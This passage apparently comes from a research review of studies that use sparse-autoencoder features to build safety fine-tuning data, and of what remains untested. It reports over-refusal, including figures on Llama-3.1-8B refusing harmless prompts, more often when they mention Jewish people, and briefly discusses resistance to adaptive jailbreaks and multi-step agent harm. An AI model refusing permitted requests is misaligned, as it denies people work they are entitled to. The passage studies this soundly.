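Some evidence suggests that the result is robust. When the team used Gemini-3-Flash instead of GPT models to write the prompts and responses, performance was very close to the main version's, though they don't give the figures. With 8,000 examples, the feature-guided mixture also came within a point of the accuracy from 120,000 real safety examples. It scored 4.3 points higher than the unguided mixture on IFEval and 2.6 points higher on GSM8K, so the fall in refusals did not come with a general loss of ability.

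Refusals may have fallen because feature guidance produces harmless prompts on a wider range of sensitive subjects, which would expose the model to more of the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. But Xue and colleagues also reduced refusals without an SAE, by rewriting harmful prompts into harmless ones. Giving the unguided version 4,000 examples with carefully matched harmful and harmless prompts would test whether the features contribute anything beyond this matching.

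### What nobody has tested

Neither study reports results for rare kinds of harm, where coverage should help most. Their tests average over many common kinds, which can hide large differences. For example, Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts on a test of hate speech, but 16.3% of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. A test of rare harms should also include some that activate no feature on the target list. Li, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a dataset as small as LIS may not cover some extreme situations well enough.

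Both studies also use only supervised fine-tuning. Many developers follow this with preference training, in which the model learns from comparisons between better and worse responses. *SparseRM* (2025) uses SAE features at that stage, but to score responses rather than to choose prompts for coverage. Preference training could preserve the benefits of a well-chosen dataset, or it could correct the same errors and make those benefits irrelevant.

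The same is true of reinforcement learning for models that reason before they answer. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) reduces over-refusal by rewarding a model for exploring unsafe ideas in its reasoning and then giving a safe answer. This method changes how the model judges a prompt, so it might need more or less variety in the training prompts.

Long agent tasks differ even more from the published tests, which judge responses to fixed prompts. An agent may take dozens of steps, and steps that look harmless individually may cause harm in combination. The opening request might activate no safety feature, and a coverage score computed from prompts would then not reflect the risk. Tests with fixed jailbreaks also provide little evidence of how well the trained model would resist an attacker who studies it and keeps changing the request after each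 failure.
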